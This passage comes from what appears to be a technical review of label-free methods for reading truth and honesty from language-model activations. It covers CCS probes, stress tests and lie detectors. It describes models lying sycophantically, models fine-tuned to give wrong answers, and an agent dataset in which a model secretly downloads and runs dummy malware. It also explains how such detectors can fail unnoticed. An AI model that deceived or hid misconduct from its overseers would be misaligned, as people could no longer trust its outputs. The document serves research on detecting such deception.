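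Alice's beliefs, however, satisfy all the rules. So does any other assignment of "true" and "false" to the two simple statements, as long as we derive the values of the compound statements from it. For 1,000 simple statements that don't imply or contradict one another, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ assignments satisfy every rule for "and", "or" and "not". A version of Theorem 1 therefore still holds. Rules about meaning, such as that anything in Paris is in France, reduce this number. But they exclude only incoherent sets of answers, so they can't rule out a false but coherent view of the world.

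Richer rules could still be useful, because a probe can find only sets of answers that the model represents. If the model represents only a few coherent sets, excluding all the incoherent ones would be real progress.

### Success that the loss doesn't explain

A third reply is that the theorems are correct but don't matter much. In a 2022 post about the CCS paper, Burns argued that deep learning has special structure that researchers can exploit. On this view, CCS can work because truth happens to be prominent in the differences between contrast pairs, even if many other features would also give a low loss. This explanation fits well with the principal component performing about as well as CCS, despite having no explicit rule about negation.

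This is the only one of the three replies that fully answers the theorems, because they cover only the loss, not which features a model makes prominent. But it gives up the original reason for trusting the method. If CCS works because of prominence, we need evidence that truth is the most prominent feature in the data at hand, and in the experiments with "Banana" and Alice it wasn't. Farquhar and colleagues regard those cases as sanity checks that any later method should pass.

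### The conjecture about later methods

Farquhar and colleagues expected better methods to avoid simple distractions such as the words "Banana" and "Shed". But they conjectured that methods based on consistency would still confuse a model's knowledge with its representations of other people's beliefs. Representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and these beliefs would satisfy most rules that knowledge satisfies.

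They also discuss Burns's suggestion that only a few features will look like truth, so people could list them and pick the right one. They doubt this because language models can represent a great many features, and representing other people's beliefs would be useful to a model.

The first part of their expectation has held up, since cluster normalization largely removes the effect of the random words. The evidence on the second part is less direct. In their 2026 stress tests, Canavan and colleagues put a professor's answer into the prompts for math problems and found that cluster normalization didn't work appreciably better than ordinary centering, either for CCS or for the principal component. This counts against cluster normalization, although it had helped CCS when the prompts included Alice's opinion.

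The professor experiment is weaker evidence that the probes find simulated beliefs. The professor's answer is a number in the prompt that matches one of two proposed solutions, so a probe could again succeed by comparing text. The test with the anti-capitalist Alice is still better, but its effect didn't appear in the replication.

The conjecture also covers methods that nobody has tested in this way. Canavan and colleagues list more sophisticated consistency rules among the ideas they left out. In the DeepMind talk, Varma suggested going beyond consistency and studying a model's internal mechanisms, in case the model represents truth in a structurally different way from other features. The theorems would not cover such a difference, because they concern only a probe's readings.

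## Is truth the feature that stands out in realistic data?

*Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* concludes that label-free methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. If so, their usefulness for finding truth depends on how often truth is the most prominent feature in the data people care about.

### Measuring salience

One measure of a feature's salience is the share of the total variance in a network's activations that it explains. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) uses regression to calculate this share, which can differ greatly between features that a network has learned equally well. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to output one easy and one hard feature of its input. It did this perfectly on new inputs, but the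 easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%. The top principal components grouped the inputs by the easy feature and hardly reflected the hard one.

This happens partly because networks learn easy features first. The gap narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first. If language models behave the same way, truth may stand out least on the questions where people most need help. For example, the correctness of a long proof is a far more complex property than its length or tone. This prediction about language models extrapolates from small networks, although Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers, the type of network behind language models.

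Another measure, which the confidence term in CCS favors, is the margin, or how far apart a direction keeps two groups of texts. Both measures depend on the size of a feature's readings, so a weak feature can lose to a strong one even if it is more consistent. Schouten and Bloem avoid this by looking for directions with a low value of

λ = Σ(*a* + *b*)² / Σ(*a*² + *b*²)

where *a* and *b* are the centered readings for the two versions of a question. The ratio is 0 if the readings always cancel, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are identical, whatever their size. But probes based on this ratio still scored only 52% on COPA and 50% on RTE, two datasets where CCS also does badly. Favoring strong features is therefore not the only problem.

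For methods that work through prompts, a feature stands out when its labels predict one another well, which is called mutual predictability. In a set of political statements, labels that follow party lines may predict one another just as well as labels that follow the facts.

### The same feature in different data

A feature's salience depends on the data as well as the model. Suppose a feature has strength *s* and takes opposite signs in the two versions of a question. If the "Yes" version has the positive sign in a share *p* of the pairs, the feature's variance is

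4*p*(1 − *p*)*s*²

Suppose a model represents two independent features along perpendicular directions: truth, with strength 1, and agreement with a professor, with strength 1.5. If both features are evenly split in the data, truth has a variance of 1 and agreement has a variance of 2.25, so the top principal component is the agreement direction. If the professor instead favors "Yes" in 95% of the pairs, the variance of agreement falls to 0.43 and the top component becomes the truth direction, even though the model is the same.

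The length of the texts can matter too. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) notes that the top direction of raw pair differences weights each pair by the squared length of its difference vector. A pair with a difference vector three times as long counts nine times as much, so a few unusual pairs can dominate.

Which feature stands out can also depend on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, studied a 32-layer version of Llama 3.1 using statements about cities with and without "not". At layer 7, a direction whose meaning flips when the sentence contains "not" explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, while a general truth direction explained about 10%. The two were about equal at layer 12, and the general direction explained more in the middle layers. Even probes trained on labeled affirmative sentences misclassified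 almost all negated sentences at layers 4 to 10.

### The stress tests

Canavan and colleagues tested label-free methods on data with three properties that standard benchmarks tend to lack: strong distractions, unbalanced training sets and questions without a definite answer. They assumed a researcher has unlabeled examples of a hard task, labeled examples of a much easier one and a base model. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which judged each claim without first writing out their reasoning.

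| Method | How it judges a claim | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | Compares the probabilities of a positive and a negative answer | Baseline |
| Random few-shot | The same, after examples with random labels | Baseline |
| Bootstrapped few-shot | The same, after examples with the model's own earlier labels | Label-free method |
| Golden few-shot | The same, after examples with correct labels | Ceiling |
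| Random probe | Uses a random direction | Baseline |
| CCS and principal component | Use directions found from unlabeled contrast pairs | Label-free methods |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Uses a direction learned from labeled number comparisons | Competitor |
| Supervised probe | Uses a direction learned from correct labels on the hard task | Ceiling |

The ceilings show what the same model can do when the training information is right.

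### Distracting features

The first tests used pairs of solutions to school math problems, one correct and one incorrect. The researchers added one distraction at a time to a randomly chosen solution, so the distraction carried no information about correctness.

- When the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer as one of the solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by over 10 percentage points.
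- When one solution had extra exclamation points, question marks and periods, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy.
- When one solution was in the past or future tense, most stayed within 2 points.

The researchers suggest that agreement with the professor is the most salient of these features to the model and tense the least.

They also used data with naturally occurring distractions. The LIAR dataset contains political statements from a fact-checking website, with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every label-free and easy-to-hard method except ensembles of principal components still matched the leaning labels better.

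Comments from a news site gave a similar result. When the task was to identify sexually explicit comments, every label-free and easy-to-hard method except bootstrapping matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

These results count against the view that pretraining has already picked out the concepts people want. The sun-poem test failed because the prompt didn't name the hidden rule, but here the prompts named the right concept in plain English and most methods still found a different one.

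The salience explanation is less secure than the results. Canavan and colleagues infer which feature is more salient from which one the methods found, so on this evidence alone it is circular to say that the methods find the most salient feature. Measuring the variance each feature explains would provide an independent check. On LIAR, the 8-billion-parameter model may also lack the information needed to classify many of the statements as true or false. That can't fully explain the results, because the ensembles of principal components matched correctness better than they matched leaning.

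### Unbalanced training data

Rare events are among the main things people want to detect without labels. Someone searching for malicious code will mostly have examples of harmless code, which should make the search harder even without distracting features.

The reason is the centering step of CCS, which removes the truth feature completely if every claim is true and weakens it if most are. Suppose the "Yes" version of a claim has a truth reading of 1 if the claim is true and −1 if false. If a share *p* of the claims are true, the average reading is 2*p* − 1, and centering subtracts this average from each reading.

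| Share of true claims | Reading of a true claim after centering | Reading of a false claim after centering | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.2 | −1.8 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.02 | −1.98 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0 | – | 0 |

The "No" versions have the opposite readings. If 99% of the claims are true, a distracting feature that splits the claims evenly and is only a fifth as strong as truth has the same variance as truth.

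Correct labels wouldn't solve this problem. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues point out that if every claim were true, no classifier trained with a convex loss could do better than chance. The "Yes" and "No" versions of the claims have the same average activation after centering, so a linear probe's loss is lowest when it gives every input the same score.

Imbalance makes the truth direction harder to find but no less useful once found. Centering shifts every claim's score by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change.

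The formula predicts that training on only false claims should be as bad as training on only true ones. When Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct math solutions in the training data, CCS and the principal component did significantly worse with only correct solutions, as expected. But with only incorrect solutions, they did about as well as with balanced data, or better.

They don't explain this. One possible explanation is that some mistakes are much easier for the model to detect than others. If half of the wrong solutions had a truth reading of −2 and half had −0.5, the average would be −1.25, and centering would leave −0.75 and 0.75. The truth direction would still have plenty of variance, even though every label was the same. Correct solutions may vary less in their truth readings.

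The researchers' other test is closer to a real application. It used 3,438 sequences of ten computer commands, written mostly by GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model. In some sequences the model was only doing an assigned task, while in others it was also secretly downloading and running a dummy malware file. The methods had to rank safe sequences above malicious ones, and the training and test sets covered different tasks.

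When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the larger model, even though its labels were only about which of two numbers is bigger. The makeup of the unlabeled training set doesn't affect this probe, because it never uses that set. On the smaller model it reached only 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS could reach with balanced data.

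Canavan and colleagues attribute the already low scores on balanced data to distractions such as answer length. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones, so a method could do better than chance just by recognizing that model's style.

### Questions without an answer

A good detector should also show when a question has no definite answer or when the model doesn't know the answer. To test this, the researchers mixed math solutions with political opinions, such as the claim that the right to bear arms should count as fundamental to personal liberty. They wanted correct solutions to score high, incorrect ones to score low and opinions to score in between.

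They measured this with relative confidence. If *G* is the set of math scores, *P* the set of political scores, and μ_G and μ_P are their averages, relative confidence is

½Var(*G*) / [½Var(*G*) + ½Var(*P*) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

Suppose the math scores are 1 and −1 in equal numbers. If every political opinion scores 0, relative confidence is 1, which is ideal. If the opinions also score 1 and −1 in equal numbers, relative confidence is 0.5, because the method is as confident about politics as about math. If those opinion scores are then all shifted by 4 points in the same direction, relative confidence falls to 0.1, because the scores mainly separate the two subjects.

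Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the math solutions, but no label-free or easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence of 60% or more. CCS mostly learned to separate math from politics. Bootstrapping did well on math but classified all the politically liberal answers as correct.

The CCS loss encourages overconfidence because it penalizes undecided readings even when the question has no answer. The supervised probe used as a ceiling avoided this problem because the researchers gave it a target of 0.5 for every opinion, which required knowing which claims were opinions.

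### Ensembles and easy labels

The tests also covered two possible remedies. The first is to combine many probes, in the hope that at least one tracks truth. Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the top principal components. In one version, they added probes one at a time, giving each a weight of 1 if its labels for the training data matched those of the ensemble so far on more than half the examples, and −1 otherwise. Combining probes can average out random errors, but not a distraction that most of the probes share.

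The other remedy is to combine unlabeled hard examples with labeled easy ones. The simplest version trains a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard examples plus an ordinary supervised loss for the easy ones. Another version uses the easy labels to weight the probes in an ensemble, making each weight proportional to

exp[(AUROC on the easy task − 0.5) / 0.1]

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy task gets about 55 times the weight of one that performs at chance. But if the other 127 probes in an ensemble all perform at chance, the better probe gets only 30% of the total weight.

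Neither remedy was reliable. Ensembles of principal components avoided political leaning on LIAR but not toxicity in the news comments. One of the ensembles weighted by easy labels ranked the math solutions poorly in the test that included political opinions. Rescaling the probes to equal variance, which should stop the most salient directions from dominating, made the ensembles worse when the prompt mentioned the professor.

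Easy labels can exclude a distraction only if it varies in the easy data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the general rule that fitting can distinguish two labels only if they differ somewhere in the fitting data. Number comparisons have no political content, so a probe for political leaning should do no better than chance on them and get little weight. But a direction that mixes truth with political leaning could classify number comparisons perfectly and then mostly track political leaning on LIAR.

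Easy-to-hard training also has problems. Poulis and colleagues found that truth probes generalized much worse to statements that take several steps to check, such as how many of five cities are in Germany. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that language models trained on only easy or only hard data fail to generalize across difficulty levels, contrary to an optimistic 2024 study.

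Labels from a different setting can be worse than no labels. *Circe* (2026) tested two supervised methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's own answers to four benchmarks. Their AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.58, while three label-free methods were above 0.55 on every benchmark, though 0.55 is not much better than guessing. One of the supervised methods had trained on questions from one of these benchmarks, but with the dataset's answers instead of the model's.

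### Newer combinations

More recent methods use small amounts of information about the hard examples. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) to predicting how people from different backgrounds answer survey questions. After a first run, a person labels the four questions where the algorithm is least confident, and the algorithm runs again with those labels fixed. This substantially improved accuracy for the three groups with the worst results, with the largest gain, 33%, for Nigeria, but made no significant difference for the other groups. Adding the correct labels lowered coherence, so the most coherent labeling for those three groups was less accurate.

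In a larger project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. One method the agents found trains a CCS probe on the strong model and, without using any correct answers, picks the sign that makes the probe agree with most of the weak labels. It then gives more weight to examples where the probe and the weak labels agree. On the task of judging which of two chat replies is better, this method and some further training closed 93% of the gap between weak and correct labels, compared with 23% for the best method tuned by people.

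The agents could submit predictions to the test set as often as they liked, so the 93% partly reflects tuning to that test. Another of the agents' methods had closed 78% of the gap, but when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, it improved results by only half a point, which was within the noise. Weak labels also do little to rule out a probe for an error that the weak model makes consistently, since that probe would agree with the labels.

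If people know what the distraction is, they can sometimes remove it without labels. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, gave models the same proposed answers under different instructions and recorded how the activations changed. Since the answers stayed the same, the changes came from the instructions, and they lay mostly along a few directions. A probe trained with labels had an AUROC of 0.815 when the prompt asked whether an answer was correct, but 0.650 when it asked whether the answer was incorrect. Removing the instruction-related directions from the probe raised the second score to 0.802, even though the researchers hadn't used the negated question to find those directions.

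This only works for something a researcher can change without changing the claim. A researcher can do that with an instruction, and probably with a professor's opinion, but not with political leaning, because it is part of a statement's content.

### Failures that nobody would notice

Researchers can detect a method's failure on a benchmark by comparing its output with the correct answers. They have no correct answers in the applications that motivate this work, such as catching an AI system that breaks the law in ways people would miss. A probe that had found political leaning instead of truth would still give confident and consistent scores. Canavan and colleagues warn that such a failure might stay hidden until it caused a catastrophe, and that good results on ordinary benchmarks would give false reassurance.

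They concede that some of their tests are unrealistic, especially the mixture of math and political opinions, where the subjects differ so much that some methods learned to tell the subjects apart. They didn't test methods that train the whole model, or AI systems that deliberately interfere with the search. They also mention a possible but untried fix for imbalance, which is to guess rough labels by prompting and then resample the data to be more balanced. But if the rough labels tracked a distracting feature, the resampling would balance that feature instead of the intended one.

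Some warning signs don't require labels. Schouten and Bloem rank directions by how strongly the two versions of a question oppose each other along them. One direction clearly stood out on Amazon reviews, where CCS works well, but several scored similarly on datasets where CCS's accuracy varied between runs. Several strong candidates are therefore a reason not to trust the top one. The check misses cases where a distraction is the only feature that stands out, because the ranking then looks the same as if the method had found truth.

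## Is there one honesty concept in a model to be found?

Several directions can also stand out because a model represents truth in more than one way. The views described so far mostly assume a single concept. If truth in geography and truth in arithmetic lie along different directions, a label-free method could return either one or a mixture of the two, and none of these would be the only correct answer. Most of the evidence on whether these directions differ comes from probes trained with labels.

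### One direction or many

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and math. Another language model labeled each answer by comparing it with the correct one. The researchers then trained a linear probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. Probes for the three datasets that mainly require recalling facts worked fairly well on one another's datasets, but the biology and math probes did not transfer well.

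They compared probes by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5, which they loosely call near-orthogonal, although a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√3584, or 0.017, so even a cosine of 0.2 would not be a coincidence. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports smaller cosines in five models between directions based on school science, biology and TruthfulQA, with most below 0.17 and none above 0.31.

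When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, it did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh. But a single probe trained on all seven did almost as well as the seven separate probes, and so did a probe made by adding the separate probes' weights. They take this as further evidence that the separate probes' directions are orthogonal, because overlapping directions should interfere when added.

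One direction can separate true statements from false ones on every task in a collection even if the model has no general concept of truth. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for true statements about geography, −1 for false ones, and 0 for statements about anything else, while the second number does the same for arithmetic. The direction (1, 1) classifies both subjects perfectly, but it fails on biology if the model uses a third number for that. Success on a subject left out of training is therefore better evidence of a general concept than success after training on every subject.

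### A spectrum of generality

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have both general and specific truth directions. They used Llama 3.3 70B and five types of statement: true by definition, true of the world, logically true, true within a work of fiction, and describing ethical behavior. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the other four. On two datasets of lies, however, the probes reached an AUROC of only about 0.55.

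One of these datasets covers sycophantic lying. The model first answers a science or math question, then gets the same question from a user who claims expertise and suggests an answer. If the model switches to the user's answer, the dataset counts this as a lie. This labeling doesn't require knowing the right answer, which is useful in this field. But a user's claim to have a PhD might actually change the model's belief, and a truth probe would then be right not to flag the new answer as a lie.

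In the other dataset, each prompt instructs the model to pretend to be dishonest, followed by a true or false statement. Because the user now expects falsehoods, the true statements are labeled as lies. Under the definition used in the MASK benchmark, a statement that the model believes isn't a lie, so a truth probe that fails here may be working properly. But a perfect truth probe would score close to 0, so a score near 0.55 suggests these probes weren't measuring plain truth either.

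A probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists but that training on one domain fails to find it. However, a sum of narrow features could produce the same result, as the geography and arithmetic example shows. And if a direction gives the right label both to ordinary true statements and to true statements that count as lies, it might represent whether a statement is what the prompt calls for, but it can't represent truth.

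They also looked for both general and domain-specific directions. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logic to 100% on a test about insider trading, and the next few directions also worked across domains. After removing these shared directions, they found others that were accurate in one domain and close to chance elsewhere. This is good evidence for domain-specific directions but weaker evidence for a single general one, because several directions at right angles to one another all worked across domains.

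Training a model as an assistant seems to increase the separation between its representations of different types of truth. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on other types of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version, but 0.62 in the chat version.

### Why geometry predicts transfer so well

The ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variance in how well one worked on the other's data. Ying and colleagues raised this to 98% with a weighted version:

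cos_Σ(*w*_A, *w*_B) = *w*_AᵀΣ*w*_B / √(*w*_AᵀΣ*w*_A · *w*_BᵀΣ*w*_B)

*w*_A and *w*_B are the two probes' directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The formula gives little weight to dimensions where the activations hardly vary. For example, the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8. If the activations have variance 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, the weighted cosine is (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09), or 0.83. Two probes that look almost opposite can therefore give very similar readings, which weakens any argument that relies only on low ordinary cosines.

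The 98% is less surprising than it looks because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The probe trained on that data was nearly perfect, so any probe whose scores closely correlate with its scores must also do well. Computing the weighted cosine also requires a probe trained with labels from the new domain, so no one can use it to predict whether a detector will work where labels don't exist.

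### Layers, prompts and two sources of one signal

Some of the apparent disunity may come from looking at only one layer. Poulis and colleagues found that truth became readable in early to middle layers for simple facts but later for arithmetic. Statements about how many of two listed cities are in France behaved like simple facts, since checking each city is enough. With five cities to count, they behaved like arithmetic. No single layer was best for every task. Asking the model to judge correctness also changed the truth directions and could improve their transfer between factual tasks.

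A single probe on a single task can also combine different signals. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect wrong answers from 12 models, then blocked the flow of information from the key words in the question. The probe's reading changed a lot for some answers, but for others it hardly changed, even when the researchers removed the question entirely. They sorted the answers by whether the probe's classification flipped, which itself creates part of the gap between the groups, but the test without the question supports the distinction.

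Answers in the second group were more often wrong and tended to be about obscure subjects. In those cases the probe may be responding to how a typical mistake looks, and the model may have no belief about the matter.

These studies all report on "truth" or "truthfulness", but their labels record different things:

| Study | Text the probe reads | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| Azizian and colleagues | The model's own answers | Whether a second model judged the answer correct |
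| Luo and colleagues | The model's own answers | Whether the answer was factually wrong |
| Poulis and colleagues | Prepared statements | Whether the statement was true |
| Ying and colleagues, five types | Prepared statements | Whether the statement was true, or the behavior ethical |
| The same, sycophancy | The model's own answers | Whether the model gave up its first answer for the user's |
| The same, inverted expectations | Prepared statements | Whether the statement went against the prompt |

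Only the sycophancy labels depend on what the model itself seemed to think.

### What this means for a search without labels

Suppose a set of contrast pairs covers *K* tasks equally, and each task has its own truth direction with strength *s*. If these directions are at right angles, the variance is *s*²/*K* along each of them and along every combination of them, so the top principal component is arbitrary. One equally good combination points toward "true" for geography and "false" for arithmetic. With seven tasks, there are 64 ways to match up the signs, not counting a reversal of all of them, and all 64 have the same CCS loss.

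A modest overlap changes this. If every two of the directions have a cosine of *c*, the variances are

- (1 + (*K* − 1)*c*)*s*²/*K* along the direction they share
- (1 − *c*)*s*²/*K* along any combination at right angles to it

For seven tasks and a cosine of 0.3, these are 0.4*s*² and 0.1*s*². The shared direction now stands out, with all the signs matched correctly, even though Azizian and colleagues would call directions this far apart near-orthogonal. But 0.4*s*² is still less than the *s*² that truth would have in a single task. A distraction that lies along the same direction in every task, such as agreement with a professor, is not weakened by pooling. Pooling tasks can therefore help a label-free method find a more general direction, but it also makes the method more likely to find a distraction instead.

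The test with "and" that Burns and colleagues sketched might also help match the signs across tasks, since a probe whose sign is flipped on arithmetic should misclassify "Paris is in France and 2 + 2 = 5".

### Why a truth direction is not an honesty direction

Even a fully general truth direction would measure a property of statements, whereas honesty depends on how a statement relates to what the speaker believes. Lie detectors usually address this by checking how the model represents its own output. If it represents what it has just said as false, it is presumably lying.

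This works only if the reading represents truth, which ordinary training data can't guarantee. In an experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a model with a secret bit must tell an ally the bit and a rival the opposite.

| Secret bit | Prescribed answer to an ally | Prescribed answer to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

On trials with an ally, the labels for the truth and for the prescribed answer are identical, so training on either set gives the same probe. On trials with a rival, the labels are opposite, so a probe's AUROCs for the truth and for the prescribed answer must add up to 1. In the last layer, probes trained only on ally trials scored near 0 for truth, while probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000. The truth could therefore be decoded from that layer, but the probes trained only on ally trials had learned to detect the prescribed answer instead.

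A model can also deceive without saying anything false. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) collected 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading statement that isn't false. For example, the misleading reply to a question about what hippos eat describes the prey of African predators. On Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on true and false statements flagged 84% of the lies, 54% of the misleading statements and 23% of the honest answers.

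When Berger put each statement after a question, in both training and testing, the probe still flagged 84% of the lies, but it now flagged 74% of the misleading statements and only 7% of the honest ones. The training labels still recorded only whether each statement was true. The probe may have learned something closer to whether the reply answers the question correctly, which would make it better at detecting deception but less specific to truth.

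*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight published linear probes and notes that they differ most in their training data. Some developers call their probes deception probes even though they are in effect trained as lie detectors, so a probe's name is a poor guide to what it measures.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

Training a model to say false things may not produce examples of dishonesty to compare with an honest copy. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may have come to believe the claim, or it may produce the words as a reflex. The researchers surveyed seven families of models with trained-in secrets and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs needed for their false statements to be lies.

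They tested for belief indirectly, for instance by having models that had supposedly learned the user's gender translate sentences whose grammar depends on it. An earlier model trained to treat the user as female still used masculine forms 23% of the time. Their own models used forms matching the intended gender in 60% of cases on average with one base model and 78% with another.

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five models with up to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Linear probes separated the activations of the "honest" and "dishonest" copies with an AUROC of at least 0.9997, compared with a best AUROC of between 0.72 and 0.84 on the original models, so there appears to be a dishonesty direction.

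A control experiment casts doubt on whether probes that separate honest models from dishonest ones are detecting honesty. Zolfaghari trained two more copies of each model on random data unrelated to honesty, and probes told these copies apart with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer on. Fine-tuning leaves detectable changes in the activations, so a probe can separate an honest model from a dishonest one just by identifying which model the activations came from.

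The fingerprint direction had an average cosine below 0.05 with the supposed honesty direction. Zolfaghari takes this as some evidence that the two are largely separate. However, each round of fine-tuning may leave its own mark. The direction that separates the control copies would then differ from the one that separates the honest and dishonest copies, even if neither had anything to do with honesty. A stronger test would train many honest and many dishonest copies and check whether a probe trained on some pairs works on the rest.

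The honesty direction's AUROC also fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 when the questions were reworded. This counts against calling the direction dishonesty, because a general representation of dishonesty should still work on reworded questions. The result is hard to explain, though, because a pure fingerprint should also still work. Zolfaghari does not claim that the direction is dishonesty, and uses the term "synthetic dishonesty" for a model trained to give wrong answers, whether or not it internally represents the correct answers.

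### What would make an internal state a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** It is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence:** It roughly obeys logic and probability, applies to compound sentences, and doesn't change when a sentence is reworded.
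- **Uniformity:** The same method of reading it works across subjects.
- **Use:** The model draws on it, in the way one draws on a belief, to decide what to output.

They object that researchers build existing probes around one condition at a time. Training on labels makes a probe accurate, but the probe may have learned "true and easy to verify online", which matches "true" on every dataset that people can label. CCS optimizes for coherence, but "believed by most Westerners" may be just as coherent as "true".

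The objection rests partly on earlier experiments. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on LLaMA 30B using true and false statements about several subjects. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, which the training data didn't cover, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions of such facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

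This model is old, and the probes were small neural networks rather than linear classifiers. Poulis and colleagues found that linear probes on a newer model handled negation well from the middle layers on. But the experiment shows how a probe can pass a seemingly demanding test on new subjects and still fail when someone adds the word "not".

The evidence on task-specific directions matters for the uniformity requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein's reason for this requirement is practical: people want to read a model's beliefs on subjects for which they have no labels. They would accept a more complicated rule, such as looking in later layers for more complex sentences, if it worked across subjects. So a model with many truth directions might still have beliefs, but finding them would require a theory of where to look.

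### Can steering show which direction is the concept?

To check use, researchers change the state, often by steering, and watch the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that such tests can't single out one direction. Their argument takes two lines:

output(*h* + α*v*) ≈ output(*h*) + α*Jv*

*J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv* whenever *Jv*₀ = 0

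Here *h* is the activation, *v* the steering vector and α its strength. The matrix *J* describes how small changes in *h* affect the output. If changing *h* along some direction *v*₀ doesn't affect the output, then adding any amount of *v*₀ to *v* makes no difference, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect. The algebra is correct, but *J* depends on the prompt, and two vectors are equivalent in general only if adding their difference to *h* leaves the output unchanged on *every* prompt.

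In experiments on two models and five traits, including truthfulness, they added random vectors of length 1 at right angles to *v*. They measured the change in the generated text with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. The average *d* was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, both below 0.2 and therefore considered negligible.

These differences may be small only because the perturbations were weak. If *v* had a length of 10, adding a vector of length 1 at right angles would turn it by less than 6 degrees. A separate test used perturbations as long as *v* and measured the change in the model's raw output scores. For truthfulness in Qwen, steering with *v* moved the scores by a distance of 113, and adding the perturbation moved them by another 118. The second distance would be zero if the perturbation had no effect on the scores.

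Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that replacing *v* with a random vector changed the scores even more, by 166. Replacing *v* both removes its effect and adds a new one. If the two effects are unrelated, the expected distance is √(113² + 118²), or about 164, so the comparison gives no evidence that the perturbations were special.

Their estimate of how many directions the output ignores is also indirect. They found that activations from 200 prompts varied appreciably along only about 60 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. But activations from 200 prompts can't vary along more than 200 dimensions, and a dimension that rarely varies could still affect the output if someone changed it. They acknowledge that they didn't verify that the output ignores dimensions with little variation.

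Even if the conclusion is right, it concerns what causes a model's outputs, not what can be read from its activations. Suppose an activation has two numbers and the output depends only on the first. Steering with (1, 0) and with (1, 5) then has the same effect, so the steering vector isn't unique. But a probe for the first number has only one possible direction, apart from scale. The result therefore undermines the claim that a vector must *be* the honesty concept because adding it makes a model more honest, but it doesn't show that a lie detector has no unique feature to read.

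How well a direction detects a concept can also differ from how well it steers the model. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports such a difference for deception. When Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on factual questions, their narrow truth directions multiplied the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by about 1.05 on average, while the general direction multiplied them by about 0.93. These effects are small, and a test on factual questions favors directions learned from facts over one that also has to cover sycophancy.

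## Can a model's belief be told apart from what its evaluator would accept?

A feature that represents truth is hardest to distinguish from one that represents what the model's evaluator would judge to be true, because the second matches every label the evaluator gives.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced the problem of training a model to report what it knows, regardless of how training has shaped its internals. They want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they find a single plausible counterexample.

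### The vault and its two reporters

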